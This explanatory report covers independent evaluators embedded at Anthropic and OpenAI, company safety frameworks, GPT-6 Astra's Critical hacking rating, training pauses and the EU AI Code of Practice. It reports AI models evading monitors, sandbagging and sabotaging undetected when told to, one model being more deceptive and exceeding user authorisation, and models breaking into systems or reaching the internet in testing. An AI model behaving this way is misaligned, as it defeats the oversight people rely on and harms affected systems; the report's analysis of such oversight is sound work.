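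On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun work at Anthropic. Six METR employees have company equipment, desks and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) explains that Anthropic can't veto the team's reports but can require it to remove certain sensitive information. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators, and is in early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

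The arrangement soon led to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

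That table helps, but readers still can't check the reasoning, so the public has to rely on METR's judgement rather than on Anthropic's alone. Much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to weigh it. Another expert might have read it differently.

**Four assessors at OpenAI.** On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations, each with a separate task. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes much of the detail:

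| Assessor | Question | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Do models covertly work against OpenAI's intentions, and would its safeguards notice? | Six staff for four months; selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems |
| METR | How did models misbehave in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards? | Checkpoints, records of training and tests, and monitoring records from that run |
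| Transluce | How well do OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour? | Six weeks from early December; a handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts |
| Goodfire | What do a model's internals reveal while it is in training? | Model internals, studied with Goodfire's own software |

METR may set its own priorities within the agreed limits. Goodfire's role is closer to a contractor's, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some of what it learns.

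The published terms limit what Apollo can make public. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but it can't ask for a removal merely because a finding is unflattering. Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo verifies it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this kind of right "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential to the project.

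Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of the pilot. OpenAI must approve the staff who take part and decides whether to grant any further access they request. OpenAI pays for computing, but Transluce accepts no fee. Transluce will see at least one model that only OpenAI's staff can use, and it may publish nothing about the results for such models. An oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full, unredacted findings, and Transluce can take disputes to it. Transluce says that these conditions are "not comparable" to employee-level access.

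The ban on publishing results for internal models is the most serious of these limits. Some of the greatest risks arise before release, and embedding is supposed to reveal them. If Transluce found that an unreleased model had learned to deceive its testers, OpenAI's board committee would learn of it but the public would not.

OpenAI also wants companies to have time to fix a problem before an outside assessor publishes a description of it. This is one of seven principles for outside assessment that it issued in September, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. The delay is sensible for a working jailbreak, which criminals could copy the same day. It is harder to justify for a finding that the company's monitoring is weak in general, because that gives an attacker little to copy.

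Researchers quickly objected that OpenAI had promised more. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that access was narrow and noted that no assessor could read the company's internal Slack messages, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees. Apollo can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance, and must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with others. Von Arx said employees help evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

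The programme still gives outsiders new information, and no law forced OpenAI to offer it. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, accepts this but concludes that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. On the published terms he is right, because participants can talk only to approved colleagues, a restriction that employees would not normally face.

### Europe's plan to score evaluators

A company could satisfy a rule requiring outside testing by choosing a friendly or incompetent tester. The AI Office is therefore developing a system for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. It presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations in July 2026. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, evaluators should know the relevant subject, have the skills to assess systemic risks, and be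 free of the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. The participants were mostly positive but suggested changes to the criteria for financial and management independence. The AI Office says its views may still change.

Embedded evaluators fit such a scheme awkwardly, because their access makes them depend on the developer's daily cooperation. The AI Office will hold a workshop on them in January 2027. The European Commission's *Call for participants* lists questions that the companies have so far answered for themselves:

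- Should there be public grades for embedded evaluators, and should a regulator award them? How should it count past work that a confidentiality agreement keeps secret?
- Should evaluators see models that only staff use, training data, incident records and advance notice of new training methods? Who settles a dispute if they want to widen an investigation?
- On what grounds, and for how long, may a company delay or redact a report? Should the report state what is missing and whether it affects the conclusions?
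- Should individual evaluators rotate, or wait for a cooling-off period before they move between an evaluator and a developer?

### Can evaluators be independent of the companies that let them in?

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR cannot be one. METR discloses that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to people at AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges observes that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have a conflict of interest. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and that any authority it has over Anthropic lasts only as long as Anthropic wishes.

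METR's record is a partial answer to this. It has published severe judgements of Anthropic's evidence and disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of what METR found most informative. An organisation that wanted only to please its host would have done neither. But readers can't know what criticism METR softened or left out, and its past criticism doesn't address Gyges's last point, because Anthropic could still end the arrangement after the next bad report. The comparison with banks also fails here, because a bank can't dismiss its government supervisors.

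Dependence on access is harder to eliminate than dependence on money. Transluce takes no fee from OpenAI, but OpenAI still decides who gets access and what they can see. Developers have the same control over government institutes that work under voluntary agreements. Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. A team that works in Anthropic's offices, on Anthropic's equipment, will struggle to be operationally independent.

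Brundage and colleagues propose remedies for several of these problems. Auditors would have to disclose financial relationships, and standard terms of engagement would make it harder for companies to shop for a favourable auditor. People moving between auditors and developers would have to observe a cooling-off period. This would weaken personal ties, but it might also exclude some of the few people who understand how companies train frontier models. Brundage and colleagues also want new ways to pay auditors. For example, companies could pay into a common fund that would choose each company's auditor.

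They would create a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American body that oversees the accountants of listed companies. The government would approve its standards. The body could punish lenient auditors by withdrawing their accreditation, but it could not make developers give strict auditors access. That would require a legal right of access, which could be created with the help of audit duties in state law and bills that would mandate outside testing.

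Even an auditor with a legal right of access would see secrets that it could not publish, so redaction needs a separate remedy. One is to have the auditor judge the redactions. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, it read the unredacted text and assessed, among other things, how much the company had removed and whether its stated reasons were sound. Readers who can't see the removed text then have an outside opinion on whether the company is hiding something important.

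Unpaid researchers have no contract through which to negotiate protection, and may not want one. Brundage and colleagues recommend "targeted safe harbors", legal protection for people who test in good faith and follow established practice. The EU code's ban on retaliation offers similar protection, but the code binds only the companies that sign it. The ban also can't protect testers from criminal liability, for example if a test produces an illegal image.

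The protection also has to leave someone responsible for accidents. When Mythos 5 published a malicious package during a test, 15 real systems installed it. Blanket immunity for testers could leave the owners of such systems with nobody to sue, so Brundage and colleagues make the protection conditional. Those conditions will be easier for METR or Irregular to meet than for a student who finds a jailbreak at home and has never heard of the established practice.

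## How do test results decide whether a company releases a model?

The leading developers have each published a safety framework, a policy that explains in advance how test results will affect a model's release. A framework needs a risk tier, a test that shows when a model has reached that tier, the safeguards that the tier requires, and a person or body who decides whether to release the model.

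A framework for the poison chatbot could be short. The tier might be "the model lets people with no training in chemistry make a working poison". For the test, 40 volunteers would attempt a harmless task of similar difficulty with the model, and 40 others would attempt it without. The model would reach the tier if its group's success rate was at least ten percentage points higher. If it did, the company would need a filter that specialists had attacked for 500 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. The head of safety would check the results and could stop the launch. The company should settle these numbers before training the model, because afterwards it has a financial interest in each of them.

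Another purpose of these policies is to give companies a strong reason to build safeguards quickly, according to the forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by someone who worked with METR on the idea in 2023. A company has that reason once it has declared an ability unsafe without specific safeguards.

### Three frameworks compared

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two main tiers, High and Critical. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on July 8 has four thresholds. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels" and sets an alert threshold below them to give staff time to prepare. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) quotes Google DeepMind's rule on who approves the response.

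| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk tier | High or Critical ability in biology and chemistry, hacking, or AI self-improvement | Help with known chemical or biological weapons; help with new ones; sabotage by misaligned AI; automated research | Critical capability levels for several dangers |
| Test | Benchmarks and expert assessments, summarised in a Capabilities Report | No fixed test; a Risk Report every three to six months weighs all the evidence | Early-warning tests with an alert threshold |
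| Safeguards | At High, enough to "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release; at Critical, during development too | Specific protections for weapons risks; broader plans for the other thresholds | A response plan, drawn up after an alert |
| Who decides | Company leaders, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group and overseen by a board committee | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, sometimes with the board and a trust | Internal councils, such as the AGI Safety Council |

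The tiers leave a lot to judgement. OpenAI's Critical tier for hacking covers a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. It also covers a model that can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. OpenAI has to decide how many systems count as "many" and which systems count as hardened. AISI and Irregular appear to use the word "hardened" differently.

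Anthropic defines its threshold for automated research more exactly. A model reaches it if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. A model also reaches it if AI progress doubles in speed, or seems about to, and automation is a plausible cause. In Anthropic's example, developers normally triple both their computing power and the efficiency of their methods in a year, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. Two years at that rate would give 9 × 9 = 81, so progress has doubled in speed if developers gain about 81 in a single year.

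However, Anthropic does not commit to particular tests, saying it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. This avoids tying the company to a test that may be useless in a year, but makes it harder for an outsider to show that a model has crossed the threshold.

Employees or executives make the decision at all three companies. Anthropic's policy has some further checks. At least 200 employees see the unredacted Risk Report, and staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously. If the company justifies going ahead largely by arguing that competitors' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the directors, must both approve. The report must have an outside review if the trust asks for one, or if the report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public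 version omits important information.

### When Anthropic could not rule out a danger

Until 2026, Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). A model needed the third level, ASL-3, if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had ruled out this ability for every earlier model. It could not clearly do so for Claude Opus 4, so it released the model with ASL-3 protections on May 22, 2025, without having established that the model had the ability.

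The protections include classifiers, exemptions for trusted users, rewards for people who report jailbreaks, and stronger security against theft of the model's weights. If Anthropic applied them to Opus 4 unnecessarily, the main harm was that some biologists had harmless questions blocked, whereas wrongly leaving them off could have led to deaths. This difference justifies acting on an uncertain result, but the argument is weaker when the safeguard requires giving up a great deal, as a halt to all development would.

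The rule also becomes harder to apply as models improve, because fewer tests can show that a model is below a threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic said in its log of policy changes that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's threshold for automating research, but that this was becoming harder to establish. It therefore also published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, which was close to what the policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold.

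### A limited release without a threshold

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to a limited group of organisations instead of the public, because the model could find and exploit flaws in software. Anthropic wanted defenders to be able to repair important software before attackers had similar tools. This favours the organisations that get access, and everyone else has to wait for them to make the repairs.

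The tiers in Anthropic's policy seem to have had little influence on the decision. None of the four thresholds in the July version concerns hacking, and Anthropic's log lists no hacking threshold removed after April. The policy therefore would not have obliged Anthropic to restrict the model. Under a clarification that took effect on April 2, the company could still pause development or take similar measures whenever it thought fit.

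### GPT-6 Astra reaches the Critical tier

OpenAI did have a tier for hacking. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model still in development. The company had reached this conclusion the night before. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

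OpenAI then looked for stronger evidence. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. Astra took control far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and found two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

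OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on September 1, the first it had given to any model, and released GPT-6 Astra two days later. A Critical rating does not prohibit release. It requires safeguards that reduce the risk enough, and OpenAI's leaders judged that they had these. The main conditions were as follows:

- **Access.** Selected organisations came first, and paying ChatGPT users and developers were to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Only a small group of testers initially got the most advanced hacking abilities.
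- **Protection against misuse.** OpenAI trained the model to refuse more reliably and added classifiers that look for hacking requests across several conversations.
- **Protection against the model itself.** Whenever Astra uses tools, automatic monitors check its reasoning and actions and can stop it. They sometimes interrupt legitimate work too.

OpenAI also needed evidence that Astra would not attack other systems on its own initiative. It took the hardest tasks from the test that had led to the Hugging Face break-in and placed tempting targets in the surrounding infrastructure. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get into them in 56 per cent of the runs, and Astra in none. In a separate simulation of more than 54,000 tasks from OpenAI staff, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour.

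But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. It had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to include anything incriminating. When researchers instructed it to evade the monitors, it could underperform on tests without being caught and sometimes carried out sabotage undetected. OpenAI notes that these results come mostly from tests in which researchers told the model to hide. Even so, they weaken the case for release, because monitoring was supposed to catch what alignment training had missed. They also mean that the monitors might miss sandbagging if Astra attempted it without being told to.

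A model's uses can also change after its release. On September 29, OpenAI (2026) added an appendix to Astra's system card, the detailed safety document published with the model, to cover "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. An agent that works all day without a person watching has more chances to do damage than a chatbot that answers one question, so the original evidence may not be enough for the new product. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, also has a Critical rating, so OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development and at release.

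### Two pauses and a cancelled release

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI stopped using its frontier models in any research run that could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It restarted its largest planned training run only on August 28. The new monitoring uses computing power equal to about 20 per cent of what the monitored models use.

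The second pause, from September 20 to October 1, covered training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models. It came after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The August controls had therefore not fully solved the containment problem.

During that pause, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within what users had authorised. OpenAI treats good alignment as one of the safeguards for a model with Critical hacking ability, so a new version can be unfit for release even if it is no better at hacking than the old one.

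Researchers quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* welcomed the decision but disagreed about its significance. Andrea Baronchelli, a complexity scientist, found it odd that anyone would debate the decision, since nobody would let a carmaker sell cars with brakes that sometimes fail. Fazl Barez of Oxford wanted independent oversight of how companies reach such decisions. He also warned that training a model to do better on the tests it failed may leave the underlying fault in place. To justify releasing a successor, a company should therefore show good results on tests it did not use in that training.

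### OpenAI's changes of November 2026

Both pauses followed incidents during testing or research, before anyone had to decide on a public release. On November 18, 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described safeguards for three stages of a model's life, with a review before it moves from one to the next:

1. **Research.** OpenAI trains frontier models without live internet access, and its strongest models continually test the containment.
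2. **Staff use.** OpenAI tests a model's alignment before employees can use it and then monitors it closely.
3. **Public release.** Safeguards must also withstand misuse and misbehaviour on a much larger scale.

A central system can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. That does not include the time staff take to decide, which could be up to 30 minutes for a severe alert under the August rules. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, a job now stops automatically if the monitors detect that a model has reached the internet.

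The review before staff use matters because employees may give a new model access to the company's code and training systems months before the public sees it. Astra already had to pass an alignment check at that stage. OpenAI says the stricter requirements are slowing its releases. However, the reviewers still work for OpenAI, and they decide how strict the reviews will be.

### How a safety case works

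OpenAI is also working towards safety cases for its frontier models. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as an organised argument, able to withstand challenge, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The nuclear and aviation industries used safety cases long before AI companies did. A safety case must explain how each test result supports its conclusion, so readers don't have to work out for themselves what follows from a list of results.

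For the poison chatbot, the main claim might be that releasing it on the company's website will not make poisonings significantly more likely. The company supports this with two smaller claims, each with its own evidence:

- The filter blocks 99 per cent of skilled attempts to obtain a recipe. In 1,000 varied attempts by a red team, ten got past it.
- Monitors catch 90 per cent of the attempts that get past the filter, before the user receives a complete recipe. The company tested them on several hundred simulated conversations.

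If both figures hold, an attempt succeeds with probability 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.001, or once in 1,000 attempts. This calculation assumes that an attempt that defeats the filter is no more likely than a simulated conversation to defeat the monitors. Suppose the company trained both systems mainly on English, and the ten attempts that defeated the filter were all in a rare language that neither system could process. All ten would then defeat the monitors too, and the true rate would be once in 100 attempts. Both test results would still be accurate, but the assumption would be wrong. The company could check it by running those ten attempts through the monitors.

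The case also depends on both systems always being switched on, and Anthropic's eleven-month gap shows that a company can't take this for granted. A good safety case lists such assumptions, who checks them, and how often, so that a reviewer knows where to look.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommended that companies produce and share such arguments, and that governments consider using them to judge compliance with future rules. On September 28, 2026, the day that news of the shelved model broke, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning continues. It described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", because each new level of ability makes models behave in ways that are hard to predict. A safety case for a frontier model has to include more judgement than one for a bridge,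 whose breaking load engineers can calculate, because no one can yet calculate when a model will deceive its monitors. A company that wants to release the model may make those judgements in its own favour.

### Can companies hold themselves to their own thresholds?

The main objection to safety frameworks is that the company writes the threshold, interprets the test and can change either when a competitor gets ahead. The companies have documented several such changes themselves:

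- In October 2024, Anthropic extended the interval between its evaluations from three months to six, after finishing one round three days late. It said that the extra time would prevent rushed testing. It also admitted that some earlier tests had lacked basic elicitation.
- In April 2025, OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and check that it did not meaningfully increase the danger.
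- On May 14, 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. The company first applied the standard eight days later.

Anthropic made the largest change in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would keep the risk acceptable. The 2026 policy separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says of the industry recommendations that Anthropic "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic still promises to delay a very capable model until it has a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, but only if it is clearly ahead of all its competitors.

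Anthropic defends this by arguing that if the most careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the best models. The argument is sound if competitors really would continue, but it is also convenient for a company that wants to continue. Three developers could each point to the other two and release models that none of them would have considered safe on its own. According to Anthropic's policy, this situation "has not yet arisen", so the company loosened its promise in advance. As a partial safeguard, it must say publicly when it considers the risk from its models significant in absolute terms, even if other companies' models are just as dangerous.

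GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, concludes in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow. GovAI values the new reports but notes that they still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself. It also fears that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

Companies have also tightened their rules. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its trust the power to demand an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. OpenAI's pauses and its cancelled release were expensive and came during intense competition, so companies do not always put a launch first. But the public knows about those decisions because OpenAI announced or confirmed them. It might never learn that a company had interpreted "hardened" a little more strictly and so kept a model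 out of the Critical tier.

The companies also reply that they want rules that bind everyone. OpenAI's *AI policy window* calls for mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do. Anthropic would like outside bodies to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether their arguments are good enough. Some legal duties already exist, and in May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate document to show how its practices match the requirements in California and the EU. A binding rule would remove a company's excuse that its competitors are less careful, if the rule covered them too.

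## What does the European Union require of the most capable models?

The European Union already has a binding rule of this kind. Since August 2, 2025, Article 55 of the AI Act has placed four duties on every company that offers a general-purpose model with systemic risk in the EU. The company must:

- evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing;
- assess and reduce the systemic risks that could come from the model's development, sale or use;
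- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay";
- adequately protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

Article 55 does not specify how much testing is required, how much risk is acceptable or how many days make a delay "undue". European technical standards are supposed to settle these details eventually. Until then, a company can show that it complies by following an approved code of practice. A company that follows neither a code nor a standard has to convince the European Commission that it complies by "alternative adequate means".

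Models on sale before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

### The code and its signatories

The European Commission published the code of practice on July 10, 2025. Thirteen independent experts wrote it, with input from more than 1,000 companies, researchers, civil society groups and others, according to the Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Two of its three chapters, on transparency and copyright, are for all providers of general-purpose models. The third, on safety and security, is only for the few companies whose models carry systemic risk. On August 1, 2025, the Commission issued an opinion that the code meets the requirements of Article 55, as CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance* reports, but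 following the code is not conclusive proof that a company complies with the Act.

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories in September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must show in some other way that it meets the AI Act's transparency and copyright rules. Meta refused to sign. The Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are not on the list either.

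The list does not show which of the smaller signatories accepted the safety chapter. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, that chapter is optional for companies that do not have or plan a model with systemic risk.

### From the first test to the launch

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) turns the four duties into a procedure that starts with a safety framework like those leading developers already publish. The company must adopt the framework at least two weeks before the model goes on sale and give the AI Office an unredacted copy. The framework must also say when the company expects to build a model that passes the highest risk tier its models have reached so far.

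While developing the model, the company runs quick tests, which can be automated, at trigger points it has chosen in advance. A trigger point might be a date, an amount of training computation, or the model gaining new users or tools. If the results are worrying, the company must look more closely. Whatever the results, it must complete a full assessment before the model goes on sale.

**Identifying the risks.** The full assessment begins with a list of possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Every company must include these four:

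- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, such as a model that makes these weapons much easier to build or obtain;
- loss of control, when people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
- cyber offence, meaning help with large, sophisticated attacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure;
- harmful manipulation, such as the use of personalised deception to change what a whole population believes.

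For each risk on the list, the company writes scenarios that describe how the harm could come about.

The company gathers background evidence, such as records of past incidents, and then tests the model. Red-teaming is one possible method, along with benchmarks, uplift studies and simulations, so a company may measure an ability without it. But if the case for release depends on a safeguard such as a filter, the company must find out how well it withstands jailbreaks and similar attacks. Some testing must also be open-ended, to look for unexpected behaviour.

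Testers must elicit the model's capabilities at least as well as the attackers in the scenario could, and must try to minimise the risk of sandbagging. The company then estimates how likely the harm is and how severe it would be. It can give a range of percentages and a sum in euros, or just a word such as "moderate".

For each of the four compulsory risks, the company defines measurable tiers of model capability. At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached. GPT-6 Astra has already reached OpenAI's top tier for hacking, so on a plain reading of the code, OpenAI needs to add a higher one.

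The company must also leave a safety margin between its test results and the point at which the risk becomes unacceptable. The margin must allow for abilities that improve after the test, abilities the testers failed to bring out, and safeguards that people bypass or switch off. The code requires an "appropriate" margin but gives no figure.

A company may continue to develop, sell or use one of the most capable models only if it finds its risks acceptable. If they are unacceptable, or soon will be, the company must reduce them before it proceeds. That can mean cancelling the launch, restricting access or withdrawing a model already on sale. The company then adds safeguards and repeats the assessment.

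By the time the model goes on sale, the company must send the AI Office a Model Report that explains why the risks are acceptable and under what conditions that explanation would no longer hold. The report must include the test results, how the testers elicited the model's abilities, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The AI Office can request more samples.

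The company does not need the AI Office's approval to launch. If the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company can send the full report up to 15 business days late, as long as it sends its main reasons for proceeding straight away. A model could be on sale for three weeks before the AI Office sees the test results. A company must normally update the report for its most capable models at least every six months. The public may get only a summary, and only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

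The code handles Article 55's fourth duty, on security, separately. A company must decide which attackers to defend the model against. These must include a group comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and a budget of up to €1 million. They must also include insiders, including AI models that try to copy themselves out of the company's systems. A model is exempt if it is less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download, since a thief would gain little by stealing it.

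### An invented model goes through the procedure

Suppose that an invented company is training an invented model called Heron 2. All the numbers here are made up too.

The company gives the model an automatic chemistry quiz after each tenth of its training. At the sixth quiz, the score jumps from 58 to 74 per cent. The company had decided to look more closely at any score above 70, so it begins to prepare the full assessment early.

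In one of its scenarios, a person with no training in chemistry uses the model to make a toxic gas. To test this, the company gives 400 volunteers a harmless task of similar difficulty. Half of them have only web search, and 20 of those 200 (10 per cent) succeed. The other half also have Heron 2 with its safeguards off, and 64 of them (32 per cent) succeed. The measured uplift is the difference, 22 percentage points.

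The company's framework has two tiers for this risk. Tier 1 begins at 10 points of uplift and allows public release behind a filter. Tier 2, which none of the company's models has reached, begins at 25 points and allows release only to vetted laboratories. Heron 2 is in Tier 1, at 22 points, so its public launch can go ahead.

The company then bases its safety margin on the error in its last assessment. Before it released Heron 1, 24 per cent of volunteers succeeded with that model's help. When it repeated the test six months later with better prompts and tools, 30 per cent succeeded. The first test had not drawn out the model's full capability, and the true success rate was at least 30 ÷ 24 = 1.25 times as high. If the same is true of Heron 2, its success rate is 32 × 1.25 = 40 per cent and its uplift is 30 points. That puts it in Tier 2, so the company cancels the public launch and offers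 the model to vetted laboratories once the safeguards for that tier are in place.

The size of the margin decided the outcome. If the company had assumed that better elicitation would raise the success rate by only 5 per cent, it would have calculated an uplift of 23.6 points and launched the model to everyone. The code would have required it to justify that assumption, but would not have ruled it out. The measured uplift is also uncertain. With 200 people in each group, its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 14 to 30 points, so Heron 2 could belong in Tier 2 even if the testers had elicited its full capabilities.

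In its Model Report, the company includes five random transcripts from the volunteers who used Heron 2. These are good for exposing common faults but not rare ones. If someone had left a safeguard on by mistake and the model had refused to help in 30 per cent of the sessions, there would be an 83 per cent chance (1 − 0.7<sup>5</sup>) that at least one of the five showed a refusal. If the graders had misjudged only 2 per cent of the sessions, the chance of seeing at least one of their mistakes would be about 10 per cent.

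### The "similarly safe or safer" exemption

For each systemic risk, companies must normally also have qualified outsiders test the model, on the terms described earlier. One of the two exceptions applies if a company searches early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and still can't find a qualified evaluator. It may then go ahead without one, but must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

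The other exception is for a "similarly safe or safer" model. The company compares the new model with an older one, the safe reference model, and must meet three conditions:

- It foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher on state-of-the-art but lightweight benchmarks, apart from minor gains that do not materially increase the risk.
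- The company knows of no difference between the models, and has no other good reason, that suggests a materially higher risk.

A model that qualifies does not need an outside evaluation for that risk, and the company does not have to give outsiders free access to it for monitoring after release. The exemption makes sense for a small, cheap version of a model that outsiders have already examined, because a second examination would be expensive and probably find little.

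However, outsiders may never have examined the reference model. A company can use any model that was on sale before the chapter was published in July 2025, provided that it knows enough about the model and has no reasonable grounds to think the model's risks unacceptable. It could use its own model from early 2025 as the reference for a new one, and no outsider would have to test either. This gap matters less every month, because a model no more capable than those of early 2025 is now far behind the frontier.

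Recent reference models are a bigger concern. A model that qualifies for the exemption can apparently become the reference for the next one, once it has completed its own assessment and the AI Office has its report. Each model in such a series might be only slightly more capable than the last, but capabilities could increase greatly over the series without any outside evaluation. This would be easier if the reference model already scored 100 per cent on the benchmarks, because its successor couldn't score higher.

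The third condition should prevent this, since a company with good reason to think a model is more dangerous can't use the exemption, whatever the benchmarks show. The company makes that judgement itself but has to justify it in the Model Report. If a reference model later loses its status, the company has six months to find another or complete the steps it skipped.

### Deadlines for reporting incidents

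The code replaces "without undue delay" with fixed periods, which begin when the company learns, or has good reason to suspect, that its model was involved.

| What the model led to, directly or indirectly | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
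| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

The first report covers what happened, who was harmed, how the model was involved and what the company is doing about it. The company must send an update at least every four weeks until it has dealt with the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. Reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. A near miss has no deadline of its own, but the company may have to revise its Model Report or review its whole framework because of it.

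Because the period begins when the company learns that its model was involved, a company that monitors its models badly gets more time. OpenAI, for example, did not connect the Hugging Face break-in to its own models until July 20, 2026, four days after Hugging Face announced it. If the break-in counts as a serious breach, the five-day period ended on July 25. The code partly addresses this problem by requiring companies to look for incidents in outside sources, such as news reports and social media.

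### Is the code too lenient or too strict?

Under the code, as under their voluntary frameworks, companies largely assess their own work. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* that companies decide what "safe" means and when to stop testing, but do not have to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public classification of these choices, which would let outsiders see what companies had chosen while leaving companies free to choose.

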